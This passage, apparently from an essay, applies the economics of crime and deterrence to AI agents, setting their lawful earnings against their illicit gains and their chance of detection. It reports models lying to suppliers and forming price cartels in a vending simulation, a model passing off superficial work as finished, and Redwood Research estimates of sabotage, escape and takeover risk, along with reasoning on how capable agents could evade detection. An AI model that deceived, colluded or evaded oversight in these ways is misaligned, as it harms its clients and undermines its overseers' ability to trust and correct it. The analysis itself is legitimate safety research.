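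Intelligence tests measure general ability more directly than schooling does. The largest study here, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), linked the test scores of 700,514 Swedish men at military conscription, at about age 18, to court records from 1973 to 2009. On a nine-point scale, men convicted of violent crime averaged 3.8 and the others 5.2. When the study compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing, the coefficient linking scores to convictions shrank from −0.19 to −0.10. Compared with a man whose chance of conviction is 6.6%, a man scoring one point higher would have a chance of about 4.5% by the first coefficient and about 5.4% by the second.

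Errors in the test explain some of the drop, because they distort comparisons between brothers more than comparisons between strangers. But if the test was reasonably reliable, these errors alone would have reduced the coefficient only to between −0.14 and −0.17, so something that brothers share must account for the rest. Comparing brothers also does not remove differences between them in traits such as impulsivity. Frisell and colleagues think the police probably identify less able offenders more easily, and that these offenders probably fare worse under interrogation and in court. If so, some of the association reflects a higher p and not more crime. The study covers only violence, where lawful earnings are least likely to determine whether someone offends.

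These studies are good evidence that more schooling reduces street crime and that more able people commit less of it. They are much weaker evidence that higher lawful income is the cause. This matters for AI systems because they don't spend their teenage years in a classroom or grow up in families, so explanations based on those experiences wouldn't apply to them.

### What AI agents could earn

The Remote Labor Index, a test built by the research organization Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives some idea of the lawful work that AI agents can do. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth a combined $143,991, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the work of a professional who completed it, and decide whether a reasonable client would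 accept the agent's version.

When the index launched in 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* put the agents' earnings at $1,810. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. The leaderboard does not include the models that have since overtaken these.

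The agents' success did not depend on how long a project took a human. They finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music or playtest a live video game, tasks a skilled person can do quickly. An agent's legitimate return may therefore jump when it learns to do one more kind of work and stay flat while it improves at others.

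Returns also depend on costs. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. The average project was worth about $630, so if the accepted ones were typical, an agent that attempted every project and was paid only for accepted work would have brought in about $100 per attempt, and would have lost money if it spent its full budget each time. An agent that could predict which projects it would complete would do much better.

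The value of AI work is rising quickly, but from a low base. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested newer models on work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models tested in November, none of which met the group's standard for employees.

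### Who keeps the earnings

None of these figures is an AI system's income. Scale AI defines "dollars earned" as the value of the projects an agent completes, but nobody pays the agent. In commercial use, the customer pays the company that runs it. A human electrician who doubles her skill can expect to receive much of the benefit, but an AI system's productivity can double while its own lawful return stays at zero.

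Suppose an AI agent can spend a day on lawful work worth $1,000, or use the day to divert $200 to some purpose of its own, with an expected sanction of $50. Let s be the share of the lawful earnings that it keeps. Its restraint margin is

M = 1,000s − 200 + 50 = 1,000s − 150

Restraint is the better choice only if the agent keeps more than 15% of the value of its lawful work. If that work becomes three times as valuable and nothing else changes, restraint's advantage at a 15% share rises from zero to $300. At a share of zero, it remains −$150 however productive the agent becomes.

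An AI system can receive lawful returns other than money. One that cares about curing patients gets what it wants by curing them, even if someone else collects the fee. A system may also value staying in operation, and its developer may keep it running only while it behaves. But an agent whose aims conflict with its owner's gets little from doing the owner's work well, so having no income of its own matters most for such an agent.

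In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that governments should give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harms, as corporations already can. They propose this for the sake of human safety, not the systems' welfare. They model humans and an AI system with different goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A right not to be harmed would do little to change this, because it gives neither side anything to lose by fighting. Contracts and property allow a long series of small trades, and the prospect of further trades gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

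Suppose trade is worth 10 a month to an AI system, and that it could gain 60 by cheating its trading partner, who would notice and never deal with it again. If the system values each month's gain at 95% of the previous month's, the future trade is worth 190, more than it would gain by cheating, so it keeps its word. The system needs enforceable contracts to count on receiving the 10 a month, and property rights to keep it. The writer Matthew Barnett's argument that AI systems would prefer trade to conquest also depends on them being able to keep what they earn.

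In the same example, the arrangement could fail as capability grows. If the system learns to make most of what it used to buy from humans, trade might be worth only 2 a month. Future trade would then be worth 38, less than the 60 the system could gain by cheating. This holds even if the total value of what the system produces has risen enormously, because only the part that depends on human cooperation gives it a reason to cooperate.

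A property right also adds less to the margin if the agent can offend and still keep its property. Like the embezzler's salary, the property then matters only because the agent could lose it if convicted.

Direct payment is a narrower proposal that does not require new rights for every AI system. A developer could promise resources to a system in return for honest work, as in Forethought's scheme for risk-averse AIs. The promise has to be credible to the system even though the developer can alter its memory, retrain it or test it with invented offers. A developer could build a record of keeping such promises, or put the money in a trust under independent human control. The trustee could spend the money on the system's behalf, so the system would not need to own anything.

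Both proposals face the objection that resources can be used for harm as well as for lawful purposes. An AI system with money can rent computing power, hire people and pay for legal or technical help in avoiding detection. A larger lawful stake could therefore also raise the illicit return and lower the chance of punishment. Restricting what the system may buy reduces this danger but also makes the payment worth less to the system. Some systems may want nothing that humans are willing to sell them, in which case no payment gives them a stake.

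It is also unclear whom to pay. Thousands of copies of a model may run at once, each for a few minutes. A payment next year gives no incentive to a copy whose only aim is to finish its current task, though it may give a strong one to a copy that shares lasting aims with the others. If AI systems can own property and do most work better than people can, human workers may end up with a much smaller share of income, which would be a serious harm even if the systems kept every contract.

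### When skill costs an agent trust

An agent with full property rights still needs somebody willing to hire it. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that some abilities make an agent less employable. People can trust one another partly because most of them are bad at hiding what they feel and find it hard to become a different person overnight. An agent that lies smoothly, or could keep up a kind persona for five years and then drop it, can't be trusted on that basis. In Grace's example, a client may prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI one if the client can be sure that the human is unable to hack the accounts but can't be sure of this for the AI.

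Suppose an agent's bookkeeping is worth $1,000 to a client, but the agent will have access to $20,000 of her money. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that it will steal the money, she will pay at most $800. A more capable agent's work would be worth $1,500 to her, but that agent also knows how to get past the bank's security, and she puts the chance of theft at 5%. She will pay it at most $500, so its legitimate return is lower even though its work is worth 50% more.

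The same problem affects promises. Grace points out that a commitment works by cutting off options, so an agent that can break any promise or get through any barrier has less to offer. This limits what contract rights can achieve, because other people will pay less for a promise they cannot enforce.

Grace argues from examples and does not measure the size of the penalty. The penalty also applies only when clients know or suspect what an agent can do. A liar whom nobody suspects can earn as much as an honest worker, and perhaps more. AI systems may find it harder than people do to escape suspicion, because developers and outside researchers test them, and any dishonesty found in one copy of a model damages the reputation of all the others.

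The Center for AI Safety found a small case of the problem in its own tests. One project called for realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the model to find this out. When the Center tried an AI judge in place of human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25%. A client who relied on that judge would have paid for nearly three times as many projects as she should have. Clients who know this will either pay a person to inspect the work or offer less for it, and both reduce what the agent can earn from honest work.

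## How capability raises illicit returns

A freelancer who passed off the bathroom images as finished work would collect the full fee for a fraction of the labour. Skill at making attractive pictures raises the price of honest design work but also makes shoddy work easier to sell. The bookkeeper's case shows the different ways capability can raise the illicit return, G.

She may get more out of each offence. If she learns to write convincing invoices for larger amounts, a forgery that used to bring in $1,000 might bring in $1,500. She may also notice more chances. Perhaps another client never checks new suppliers and would have paid a false $2,500 bill all along, but only someone who understands its accounts could see this. And clients may give her more access because she is good at her job. A client who used to send her receipts might let her pay its bills, which puts its bank balance within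 her reach.

Lochner mentions larger hauls and more frequent opportunities in a footnote but does not separate them, because he expects both to affect behaviour in much the same way. But they can grow at very different rates. G counts only the best harmful option, so a newly noticed opportunity raises G only if it is better than the ones the agent already knew about. If hauls are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, the best of three opportunities is worth $750 on average and the best of nine is worth $900, so further searching soon adds little. If most hauls are small and a few are enormous, further searching continues to add a lot. In a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2, a standard model of such lopsided quantities, looking at four times as many opportunities roughly doubles the expected value of the best one.

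Capability can also make unprofitable offences profitable by lowering their cost. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* describes a study of spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for a particular target. AI cut the cost by 90% and made large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. In the study's experiment, 54% of people clicked on a link in the AI-assisted messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic messages. Not every click leads to a theft, but lower costs can make even a small average return profitable. If a tailored message costs $20 to write and brings in $15 on average, the fraudster loses $5 by sending it. If AI cuts the cost to $2, the fraudster makes $13 per message and may have millions of people to target.

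### Access granted to useful agents

An embezzler steals what somebody has entrusted to her, so the most she can take depends on her position. Suppose a shop assistant who earns $30,000 a year could steal $200 from the till. Ten years later, she has been promoted to finance manager because she is good at her lawful work, and she earns $90,000 and could steal $500,000. Her pay has tripled and her potential illicit return is 2,500 times as large, although she has learned nothing about stealing.

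An employer can limit how much a manager can steal. If every payment above $5,000 needs a second signature, she can take at most $5,000 at a time, however capable she is. But the rule takes up another manager's time, especially when she handles many payments, which is also when her work is most valuable. The employer therefore has a reason to relax the rule for the people it relies on most.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* applies similar reasoning to AI systems. When the essay appeared, companies mostly kept AI out of high-stakes work, restricted what it could do and checked its output where mistakes would be serious. According to the essay, this was mainly because heavier use of such limited systems would have been pointless. More powerful systems would be very productive if they behaved well, so companies are expected to run them autonomously,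 on a massive scale and with wide powers.

The essay also predicts that capable systems will be better at using whatever access they have, for example to sabotage safety research or escape their developer's control, and that they are more likely to have aims that conflict with their developer's and to hide them. A change in a system's aims changes what counts as a gain to it. For example, a system that only wants to do its job well gets no illicit return from a password to the company's bank account.

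Redwood Research has made rough guesses about the combined effect if developers made no particular effort to deal with hidden misalignment. AIs that made AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance is about 5% for AIs that made it ten times as fast and 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it fully. The essay calls these numbers very uncertain, and they don't show how much of the increase comes from access.

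### Schooling and white-collar arrests

Lochner distinguishes street crime from forgery, fraud and embezzlement, which reward marketable skills. He does so partly because street criminals tend to be young, with low IQ scores and little schooling.

Lochner's model also gives each person a criminal ability separate from their other skills. Skill at burglary makes studying less worthwhile, but someone skilled at fraud can still benefit from studying accountancy, which raises earnings from both legal work and fraud. Lochner therefore expected white-collar crime to fall less with schooling than other crime does, or even to rise.

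He had no survey of individuals that covered white-collar crime, so he used FBI arrest figures for forgery and counterfeiting, fraud, and embezzlement, sorted by state and age group, and census data on schooling up to 1980. He compared groups of men born at different times in the same state to see whether the police arrested more men from the better-schooled groups. He controlled for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, each state's usual age pattern, national trends and age patterns in each offence, and the share of each group that was black.

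An extra year of average schooling was associated with 11% more white-collar arrests. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 25%, which is too wide to establish that schooling increases white-collar crime. The contrast with violent and property crime is better supported than the 11% figure. Lochner and Moretti used the same method and found a fall of just over 10% for those crimes, which is well outside this range.

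However, arrests are a poor measure of fraud. Lochner and Moretti found that arrests for street crime closely tracked reported crimes, but there are too few incident reports to check this for white-collar crime. If skilled fraudsters are better at avoiding arrest, a possibility Lochner raises, arrest figures understate how much white-collar crime educated people commit.

The figures also can't separate skill from access. A better-schooled generation contains more bookkeepers and bank clerks, so more people have something to embezzle, even if schooling made none of them better at it. The ages of those arrested raise the same problem. Arrests for violent and property crime peak between 16 and 18, while white-collar arrests peak later and decline more slowly. Lochner thinks rising skill explains this difference better than the idea that people simply mature out of crime. But access could also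 explain it, because few 17-year-olds control a company's accounts.

### Coffee, oil and the size of the prize

G can also rise because there is more to take, without any change in the agent. In Colombia's civil war, for example, the armed groups both hired workers and lived partly by theft. Left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries recruited in the countryside, and the paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage. Thieves drilled so many holes in the main oil pipeline that it became known as "the flute". In one case the mayors of six oil municipalities gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets.

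In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2009), an early version of a paper published in 2013, Dube and Vargas tested whether changes in the world price of coffee or oil affected violence more in the Colombian municipalities that produced a lot of it. They compared about 900 municipalities, using records of more than 21,000 war-related events between 1988 and 2005. World prices are useful for this test because they change for reasons that have little to do with fighting in any one town.

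Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. As a result, the average coffee municipality had 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties than places that grew no coffee. Household surveys showed that rural wages had also fallen, so people gave up less by joining an armed group. Oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 13% in the average oil-producing municipality and 27% in the average municipality that oil passed through. Local governments in the oil region collected more revenue from natural resources, which gave armed groups more to seize or extort.

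Coffee and oil differ in many other ways, so Dube and Vargas looked at more exports. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco also coincided with less conflict, and higher prices for coal and gold with more. Satellite images showed no extra planting of coca, the raw material of cocaine, in coffee areas, which suggests that ruined coffee farmers had not turned to it. The government had not stopped fighting either, since its attacks increased after both price changes. Massacres and attacks on infrastructure also rose in the oil region, which should not have happened if the paramilitaries there had merely been guarding it for the state.

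The percentages compare some municipalities with others, so they don't measure how much the price changes affected violence in Colombia as a whole. The study is also about prices, not ability. It is useful here because it observed wages and the prize separately, and violence responded to both.

An invented economy that fits Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model shows how each kind of boom changes L and G. Its 1,000 people can work or steal, and nobody punishes theft. The thieves' share of output is 0.5% times the square root of their number, so 100 thieves get 5%. As in the original model, work and theft end up paying the same.

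| | Wage before theft | Income from capital | Number of thieves | What a worker or thief ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 | $10,000 | 100 | $9.50 |
| After a coffee boom | $12 | $9,000 | 77 | $11.48 |
| After an oil boom | $9 | $14,000 | 163 | $8.43 |

Both booms increase total output, but workers and thieves are both poorer after the oil boom. The coffee boom raises L more than G, while the oil boom raises G and lowers L.

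Dal Bó and Dal Bó expect a similar result when growth favours highly skilled workers over less skilled ones. One person's increase in capability can therefore raise somebody else's illicit return. If software engineers become twice as productive and cleaners don't, cleaners can gain more by stealing because the engineers have more to take, even though the engineers themselves would now lose more by stealing.

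The model requires theft to be labour-intensive, and theft by software may not be. If thieves mainly need computing power, a boom in industries that use the same computers makes theft more expensive and, by the model's logic, could reduce it.

### What AI agents could take

Researchers have estimated the illicit returns to AI in dollars by testing agents on smart contracts, which are programs that automatically hold and move money on a blockchain. Anyone can read the code, and a simulation can reproduce a contract exactly as it stood on a given day. An agent that finds a flaw can "steal" the money in the simulation without harming anyone, and the amount it takes is a measure of G.

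In a 2025 project, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the research programme MATS, collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed since 2020. Ten AI models found working attacks on 207 of them, worth $550.1 million. Some of those thefts could have appeared in the models' training data, so the results for contracts robbed after that data ended are more informative. On these, the success rate rose from 2% to 56% in a year, and the simulated takings rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, doubling about every 1.3 months.

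Some of that growth came from taking more money per flaw and some from finding more flaws. On one contract, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 found the same flaw, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5, which was more thorough, took $3.5 million. On other contracts, the amount taken depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complex the attack was. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the total value, so the trend depends heavily on when a model first exploited either of them.

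In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in May with 12 newer cases. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models, the doubling time had fallen from 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 to 0.7 months since. Because Mythos Preview already succeeded on every case, the total has little room to grow, and researchers can't learn much about its successors from this set of contracts.

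Tests that count successes also show a large increase. Cheng and colleagues report results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software, with some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran both models itself, and some critics thought it was exaggerating. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that one of their arguments was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. This suggests that the ability is more widespread rather than that it is small.

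Owners can use the same agents to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. An agent's illicit return therefore depends on how capable it is compared with the defenders. If both improve together, G might not rise at all. But *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that costly attacks are still common, even though projects hire security firms and run contests in which auditors race to find flaws.

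### Dishonest profits in a simulated business

Commercial agents will have chances to cheat while doing ordinary work, even though most will never try to rob a smart contract. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Andon Labs instructs it to maximize its bank balance and tells it that nothing else will count.

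Several of the highest-earning models broke ordinary rules of business. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made $11,182 on average and proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games in which it competed with other models. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. In one run, after a supplier refused to give Claude Opus 5.5 a discount, the model told a competitor that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

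The highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, made $15,515 and never lied. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion every time it considered it, but it lied to suppliers and earned $9,235. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol and earned an amount between theirs. These results don't show that more successful models cheat more. They also don't show how much the cheating earned, which would require running the same model with and without the option to lie. The competitor's matching offer does show that lying can be profitable.

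Failure can also make harmful options attractive. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose to recover their losses, and their choices were often harmful. The problem for these agents was low legitimate returns (L), whereas GPT-6 Sol was already making good money when it lied.

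### Why the growth rates can't be compared

Simulated theft from smart contracts has recently doubled every 0.7 months, while the record balance in Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month. These figures don't show that G is growing much faster than L, partly because the first is a percentage growth rate from a base near zero and the second is a dollar increase. The vending balances also include whatever the models gained by lying, so they don't measure lawful returns alone.

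The choice of targets makes an even larger difference. Real attackers had already robbed every contract in the main theft tests. Xiao and colleagues point out that the profit therefore can't be calculated, because a thief would first have to find the vulnerable contracts. They also tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two that it could exploit, a success rate of 0.07%, compared with 56% on the preselected contracts. The two flaws were worth $3,694 in total, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. If the search had cost half as much, the profit would have been $1,956, so falling costs could raise G very quickly.

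The theft totals also count the best of eight attempts at each contract, whereas the vending results are averages. A thief can usually empty a contract only once, so $35 million is not a yearly income. Tests of lawful work bias the comparison the other way when they leave out the work of finding customers, as tests on ready-made freelance projects do. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs have to think up real businesses and attract buyers themselves, and many of the businesses have lost money, including one that was down $177 after four sales.

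A fair comparison would give one agent the same budget and time for lawful work and for theft, make it find its own customers and victims, and subtract its costs from the proceeds of each. On the illicit side, GPT-5's search comes closest to this, and its figure of $218 is much less alarming than $4.6 million. The $218 figure is also out of date, since GPT-5 is several generations old.

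## How capability changes the chance of being caught

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. He arranges to be sent to the king of Lydia as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one.

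The ring reduces the chance of punishment, p, to zero. The expected sanction, pS, is then zero however large S is, so the threat of execution deters the wearer no more than a small fine would. The margin shrinks to L − G. A bookkeeper with the ring who could earn $400 honestly or $1,000 by forgery would have a margin of −$600 whatever the penalty. The ring probably also raises G, because invisibility lets the wearer reach more things.

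Unlike the ring, real offenders' capabilities reduce the chance of punishment, p, without eliminating it. If the chances of detection, identification and punishment, each given the previous step, are 50%, 40% and 50%, p is 10%, and an offender who halves any one of them halves p. *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) points out that victims of computer crime can detect an attack and still rarely see anyone punished, because attackers hide their identity and countries often fail to cooperate.

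The chance of punishment also depends on how often an agent offends. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) notes that if each offence carries a chance p of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten forgeries at 10% each give a 65% chance of conviction. A single forgery for ten times the amount would be safer even if its size doubled the risk to 20%. Stigler concludes that criminals have a strong incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums, especially since the police learn an offender's habits. An agent that can manage one large theft instead of many small ones is therefore somewhat less likely to be convicted, even if it is no better at hiding. But Stigler also expects the authorities to pursue large crimes harder and victims to guard large sums more closely.

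### Paying for a lower chance of punishment

Becker's basic model treats p as something that the authorities set. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders spend resources to reduce it. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, set out a version of this model in which an offender chooses x, the amount to spend on concealment, to minimize

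p(x)S + x

Spending more on concealment lowers p, the chance of being caught, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The offender stops when another dollar would reduce expected punishment by exactly a dollar. If the sanction, S, rises, the same reduction in p saves more money, so the offender spends more on concealment.

Suppose an offender who spends x dollars on concealment is punished with probability p = 50% / (1 + x/500). Spending nothing leaves a 50% chance of punishment, and spending $500 cuts it to 25%. A more skilled offender gets the same reductions for a quarter of the price. The table shows how much each offender would choose to spend, and the sum of that spending and the expected punishment.

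| Penalty | Ordinary offender spends | Chance of punishment | Total cost | Skilled offender spends | Chance of punishment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $500 | 25% | $1,500 | $375 | 12.5% | $875 |
| $9,000 | $1,000 | 16.7% | $2,500 | $625 | 8.3% | $1,375 |
| $16,000 | $1,500 | 12.5% | $3,500 | $875 | 6.25% | $1,875 |

The harsher penalty still deters, because it raises the total cost in both cases, but it deters much less than a legislator who took p as fixed would expect. Quadrupling the penalty would quadruple the cost to an offender who could not hide, but it multiplies the ordinary offender's cost by only 2.3. Imposing a cost of $3,500 on the skilled offender would require a penalty of about $52,600 instead of $16,000.

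In the restraint margin, spending on concealment is subtracted from G, the illicit return. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2006) treats this spending as part of the effective penalty, because a fraudster minds losing a dollar to a cover-up as much as losing it to a fine. The fall in p alone therefore overstates what an offender gains by hiding. At a penalty of $9,000, the ordinary offender spends $1,000 on a cover-up to cut the expected sanction from $4,500 to $1,500, for a net gain of $2,000. Skill is valuable to an offender because it lowers p while using up less of the illicit return.

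Society gets nothing for the money that offenders spend on hiding, so Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, disputes how general that conclusion is. Prison is expensive for everybody, and what offenders spend on hiding may replace some punishment that would have been more wasteful. They disagree about what a society should want, but both accept that offenders respond to penalties by hiding.

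### How a harsher penalty can increase crime

In the table, each person decides only whether to offend once. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) finds that harsher punishment may increase crime when offenders can reduce their expected punishment through concealment. This could happen, for example, if an offender pays for concealment once and uses it many times.

Suppose a thief's first theft of the year would bring in $1,550, and each later theft $100 less than the one before. Each theft carries a 20% chance of punishment. For $5,000, the thief could buy protection that cuts that chance to 5% per theft for the whole year.

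- With a penalty of $2,000 per theft, the protection isn't worth buying. The expected punishment is $400 per theft, and the thief stops after 12 thefts, when the next one would bring in less than that.
- With a penalty of $4,000, an unprotected thief would stop after 8 thefts and make $3,200. A protected one faces an expected punishment of only $200 per theft, commits 14 and makes $4,800 after paying for the protection.

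Doubling the penalty has raised thefts from 12 to 14 but reduced expected punishments from 2.4 to 0.7, so a police chief who counted convictions would think the policy had worked. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, found a similar paradox in an extension of Malik's model, where more repressive policies lead to fewer arrests even though offenders may be committing more crimes.

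Nussim and Tabbach find that better lawful opportunities don't have this drawback, because they reduce both crime and concealment. If every theft also cost the thief $300 in lawful pay, the protection would no longer be worth its price even at the $4,000 penalty, because there would be too few profitable thefts to spread the cost over. The thief would go unprotected and stop after 5 thefts. The restraint margin doesn't show this advantage of raising L, because a dollar of L and a dollar of pS change it equally. As with the embezzler, though, the advantage applies only if the offence takes something away from lawful work.

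Friehe and Miceli identify another way a harsher penalty can increase crime. When the penalty leads offenders to hide more, the police may cut back if concealment makes each extra hour of their work less productive. In their model, crime can rise with the penalty only if enforcement effort falls. If concealment makes extra police work more productive, the police work harder and crime falls.

Stiffer penalties for perjury or destroying documents make the original offence less attractive, but Sanchirico objects that they also give those who commit it anyway a reason to cover up the cover-up, and so on without end. He prefers to make concealment less effective by designing investigations to exploit human weaknesses. For example, liars find it hard to keep a detailed story consistent under questioning, and conspirators may secretly keep copies of incriminating documents to trade for leniency.

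A sufficiently capable agent may not have the weaknesses that get people caught. Sanchirico argues that lying successfully takes at least as much work as detecting a lie, because the liar has to find and fix every inconsistency that an investigator might look for. That work is a real obstacle for people with ordinary memories and limited time, but it would do little to stop an agent that could check its story in seconds and had no accomplices to betray it.

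### Penalties that have to rise as detection falls

When the chance of punishment falls, the penalty must rise proportionately to keep the expected sanction the same. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the standard formula. If an offence does harm h and the aim is to make the offender expect to pay for it, the fine should be h/p, where p is the chance of punishment. For a harm of $1,000, the fine should be $4,000 when p is 25% and $8,000 when p is 12.5%.

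Detection is expensive, and large fines cost little more to collect than small ones, so Becker's approach implies that a government could save money by catching fewer people and fining them more. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, raising the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 while lowering the chance of being caught from 25% to 10% keeps the expected fine at $1,000.

A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of being caught, p, only until the penalty reaches a ceiling, such as everything the offender owns. If the largest possible penalty is $20,000, the expected fine can stay at $1,000 only until p falls to 5%. Below that, the maximum expected fine falls in proportion to p, to $500 at 2.5% and $200 at 1%.

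Restraint has the higher expected return only when p, the chance of being caught, exceeds (G − L)/S, so a limit on the penalty S also sets a minimum for p. Forgery brings the bookkeeper $600 more than honest work before any punishment. If the most she can lose is $30,000, restraint is the better choice only when p is above 2%. At 1%, the penalty would have to be more than $60,000, which exceeds what she can lose. A harsher statute can't deter her at that point, so the remaining options are to catch more offenders, reduce what they can take or improve their lawful alternatives.

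Differences between offenders create a problem even below the ceiling. Becker's argument for high fines and low detection assumes that p, the probability of being caught, is the same for everyone. Bebchuk and Kaplow show in *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* (a working paper, with a later version published in 1993) that the argument may not hold if some people are harder to catch and the authorities can't identify them before spending money on an investigation.

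Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm, and careless offenders have a 30% chance of being punished while careful ones have a 20% chance. A fine of $4,000 makes their expected fines $1,200 and $800, both fairly close to the harm. The government then cuts policing, which lowers both chances by 15 percentage points, and raises the fine to $10,000. If there are equal numbers of careless and careful people, the average expected fine is still $1,000, but the careless now expect to pay $1,500 and the careful only $500. A careful person will therefore commit an offence worth $600 to her, although it does $1,000 of harm, while a careless person will forgo one worth $1,400 to him, such as parking illegally in an emergency. These losses can outweigh the savings on policing, so a smaller fine with more detection may be better.

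The worry about deterring careless people too much makes sense for parking and minor regulation, but much less for fraud. For serious harms, the careful offender in the example matters more, because a penalty that looks adequate for the average offender can be far too small to deter the most capable ones, who may also do the most damage.

If the police learn how careful an offender was only after an arrest, a court could in principle fine careful offenders more to make up for their lower chance of being caught. An expected fine of $1,000 would require a fine of about $6,700 for an offender with a 15% chance of being caught, and $20,000 for one with a 5% chance. But the larger fine would give careful offenders more reason to hide how carefully they planned.

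### Do abler offenders escape more often?

Ehrlich expected education to help offenders avoid arrest. He also gave a reason why differences in the chance of being caught should grow over a criminal career. Offenders who depend more on crime and are better at protecting themselves gain more from investing in protection. He therefore expected arrest statistics to under-represent professional offenders and over-represent occasional and less skilled ones.

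In criminology, the differential detection hypothesis holds that less intelligent offenders are more likely to be caught. In its strong form, people with low intelligence scores commit no more crime than others and are only caught more often. To test it, researchers need to know about offences the police missed, so they usually ask people what offences they have committed.

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and Delinquency*, compared teenagers in a New Zealand birth cohort who were known to the police for delinquency with others who admitted delinquency but had no police record. The two groups had similar IQ scores, and both scored lower than teenagers who had not been delinquent. This is strong evidence against the idea that low IQ is associated with delinquency only because less able offenders are caught more often. It is weaker evidence that ability has no effect on the chance of being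 caught, because a modest effect is hard to find in a sample of young offenders from one city.

Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018), in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, did find that, among people in a longitudinal American sample who reported offending, those with higher verbal ability were more likely to have avoided arrest. The studies are compatible if abler people both commit fewer of the offences that surveys ask about and get away with a somewhat larger share of those they commit.

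A simple calculation shows how detection can distort the comparison. For uncommon offences, the ratio of two groups' conviction rates is roughly

ratio of offending × ratio of p

If a more capable group has a third as many convictions per person as another group, and its members are half as likely to be punished for each offence, they offend two-thirds as often. Using convictions to measure crime would make the difference in offending look twice as large as it is. If the more capable group's members were instead a third as likely to be punished, the same conviction rates would mean that both groups offend equally often.

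In the Swedish conscript study by Frisell and colleagues, a man who scored one point higher on the nine-point scale had a conviction risk of about 4.5% instead of 6.6%. If detection explained all of that difference, each extra point would have to cut the chance of conviction for the same conduct by about a third, and a man three points higher would be less than a third as likely to be convicted. That effect seems too large for violent crime, where the victim can often identify the attacker, but a smaller one is quite plausible.

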